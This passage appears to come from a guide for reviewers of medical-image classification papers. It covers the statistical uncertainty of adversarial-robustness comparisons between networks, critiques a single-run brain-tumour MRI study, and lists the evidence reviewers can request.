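The comparison with DenseNet121 has the same gap. The 26.8-point lead has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of test images, if the two networks' errors are unrelated. To include variation between runs, readers can take a standard deviation from a similar study and use it for both networks in the formula of Sanchez and colleagues. The table uses standard deviations from the PGD results of Cho and colleagues and of Rodriguez and colleagues, assuming that both designs vary equally.

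| Source of the standard deviation | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, photographs, adversarial training | 0.16 | 22 to 32 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-50, chest X-rays, ordinary training | 1.23 | 21 to 33 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-50, retinal scans, ordinary training | 11.56 | −6 to 59 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-50, dermoscopy, ordinary training | 14.91 | −15 to 68 |

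The answer depends almost entirely on which study the reader borrows from. The dermoscopy value comes from the same type of image as the paper being judged but a different type of training, while Cho and colleagues used the same type of training on different images. The low value for chest X-rays is also misleading, because ResNet-50's mean accuracy under that attack was only 0.83%, which left the scores almost no room to vary. All the values from Rodriguez and colleagues also include the effect of changes in the data split.

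A safer approach is to calculate how large the standard deviation would have to be to undo the conclusion. Here it would have to be about 9.5 points for each design. Adversarially trained networks have varied far less than that in the published studies, so ConvNeXt would probably still lead after retraining with the same procedure on these images, but it might not lead on other images. When Rodriguez and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-8 and ResNet-50, ResNet-8 scored higher on chest X-rays (82.14% against 61.11%) but lower on retinal scans (47.28% against 67.95%), though they published only one score for each network on each type of image.

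Accuracies alone aren't enough to judge a small lead. Christodoulou and colleagues provide charts where reviewers can look up the probability of a false claim from the size of the lead and of the test set. In the dermoscopy benchmark, the ordinarily trained DenseNet121 classified four more clean images correctly than ResNet-50. By their method, the probability that ResNet-50 is really at least as good is about 37%. If DenseNet121 was also correct on every image that ResNet-50 got right, the probability would be 3%. Readers can't tell which probability applies without the predictions for each image.

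### A brain-tumour study with unrecorded seeds

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) evaluates several models for brain MRI, without adversarial attacks. Every number it reports comes from a single training run, and Alshamlan is unusually open about the loss of the seeds and software versions. These limitations weaken some of the paper's conclusions more than others.

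The main result concerns a classifier that sorts images into three tumour types and "no tumour". A rule withheld the classifier's 18 least certain predictions out of 1,000, and 12 of those 18 were wrong. Withholding them reduced the error rate from 3.40% for all predictions to 2.24% for the rest. These counts are exact for this network, even if another seed would give different ones. They don't show that the rule would work as well on new images, because Alshamlan can't rule out having chosen the rule's thresholds on the test images.

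The class-wise scores also show that the network recognised all 140 tumour-free images and labelled 141 images "no tumour", so it missed one of the 860 images with a tumour. In the other 33 errors, it confused one tumour type with another, but the published totals aren't enough to work out which types.

A second model graded gliomas as high or low grade, with 74.03% accuracy on 1,032 image slices. Always answering "high grade" would have scored 79.46%, so the model did worse than a constant answer on these slices. A model could reach 74.03% without identifying any low-grade slices, so the lower bound on recall for that class is zero. The confusion matrix shows that this model identified only 19 of 212 (9.0%).

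A single run can't show that the network's design, DenseNet121, is unable to learn the task. Alshamlan withdraws an earlier claim that another seed would not have helped, but still says the result shows that "a standard architecture fails on this task". The surviving records also list accuracies of 85% and 81% for the same model, from evaluations that Alshamlan can't reconcile with the 74.03%.

The weakest conclusion is that combining three segmentation networks improved the mean Dice score by 0.0202 over the best single network. Alshamlan notes that changing the seed alone could produce a difference that large. The scores for individual patients were lost, so Alshamlan tried to read them off a published plot. Three methods gave means of 0.816, 0.821 and 0.826, compared with the reported 0.815. The error was up to about half the claimed gain, and Alshamlan withdrew the significance tests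 based on these values. Numbers read off other plots are likely to have similar errors, but counts derived from printed scores can be exact.

### What reviewers should request

Most of the useful requests need no further training. A reviewer can make them in this order, starting with the best value for the effort:

1. **The number of runs and the selection rules.** Authors can state in a few sentences how many networks they trained, and how they chose the settings, checkpoint and run. Without this, readers can't tell a typical run from the best of many.
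2. **Class sizes and confusion matrices, clean and attacked.** These take minutes if the authors saved the predictions for each image, which they should also release. If they didn't, a 20-step PGD attack on the dermoscopy test set takes 13,200 gradient computations per network, about 1% of one adversarial training run in that study.
3. **The majority-class score, an interval, and an explanation of any impossible or surprising result.** For the dermoscopy benchmark, the first question would be why accuracy rose under FGSM. The authors could recompute the batch-normalisation statistics on clean training images and test the saved networks again.
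4. **A stronger attack on the saved weights.** Adding FAB and more restarts would show whether 73.79% is still too high.
5. **A claim that matches the evidence.** With one run per design, the authors can say that this ConvNeXt network withstood the attack better than the other four networks. Changing the wording costs nothing, but it gives readers no new evidence.
6. **Repeated runs for the main comparison.** Four more adversarial training runs each for ConvNeXt and DenseNet121 would make five per design. That is eight extra runs, compared with 20 for all five designs. This request is the most expensive, and it becomes essential if the authors want to keep a claim about designs or training methods.
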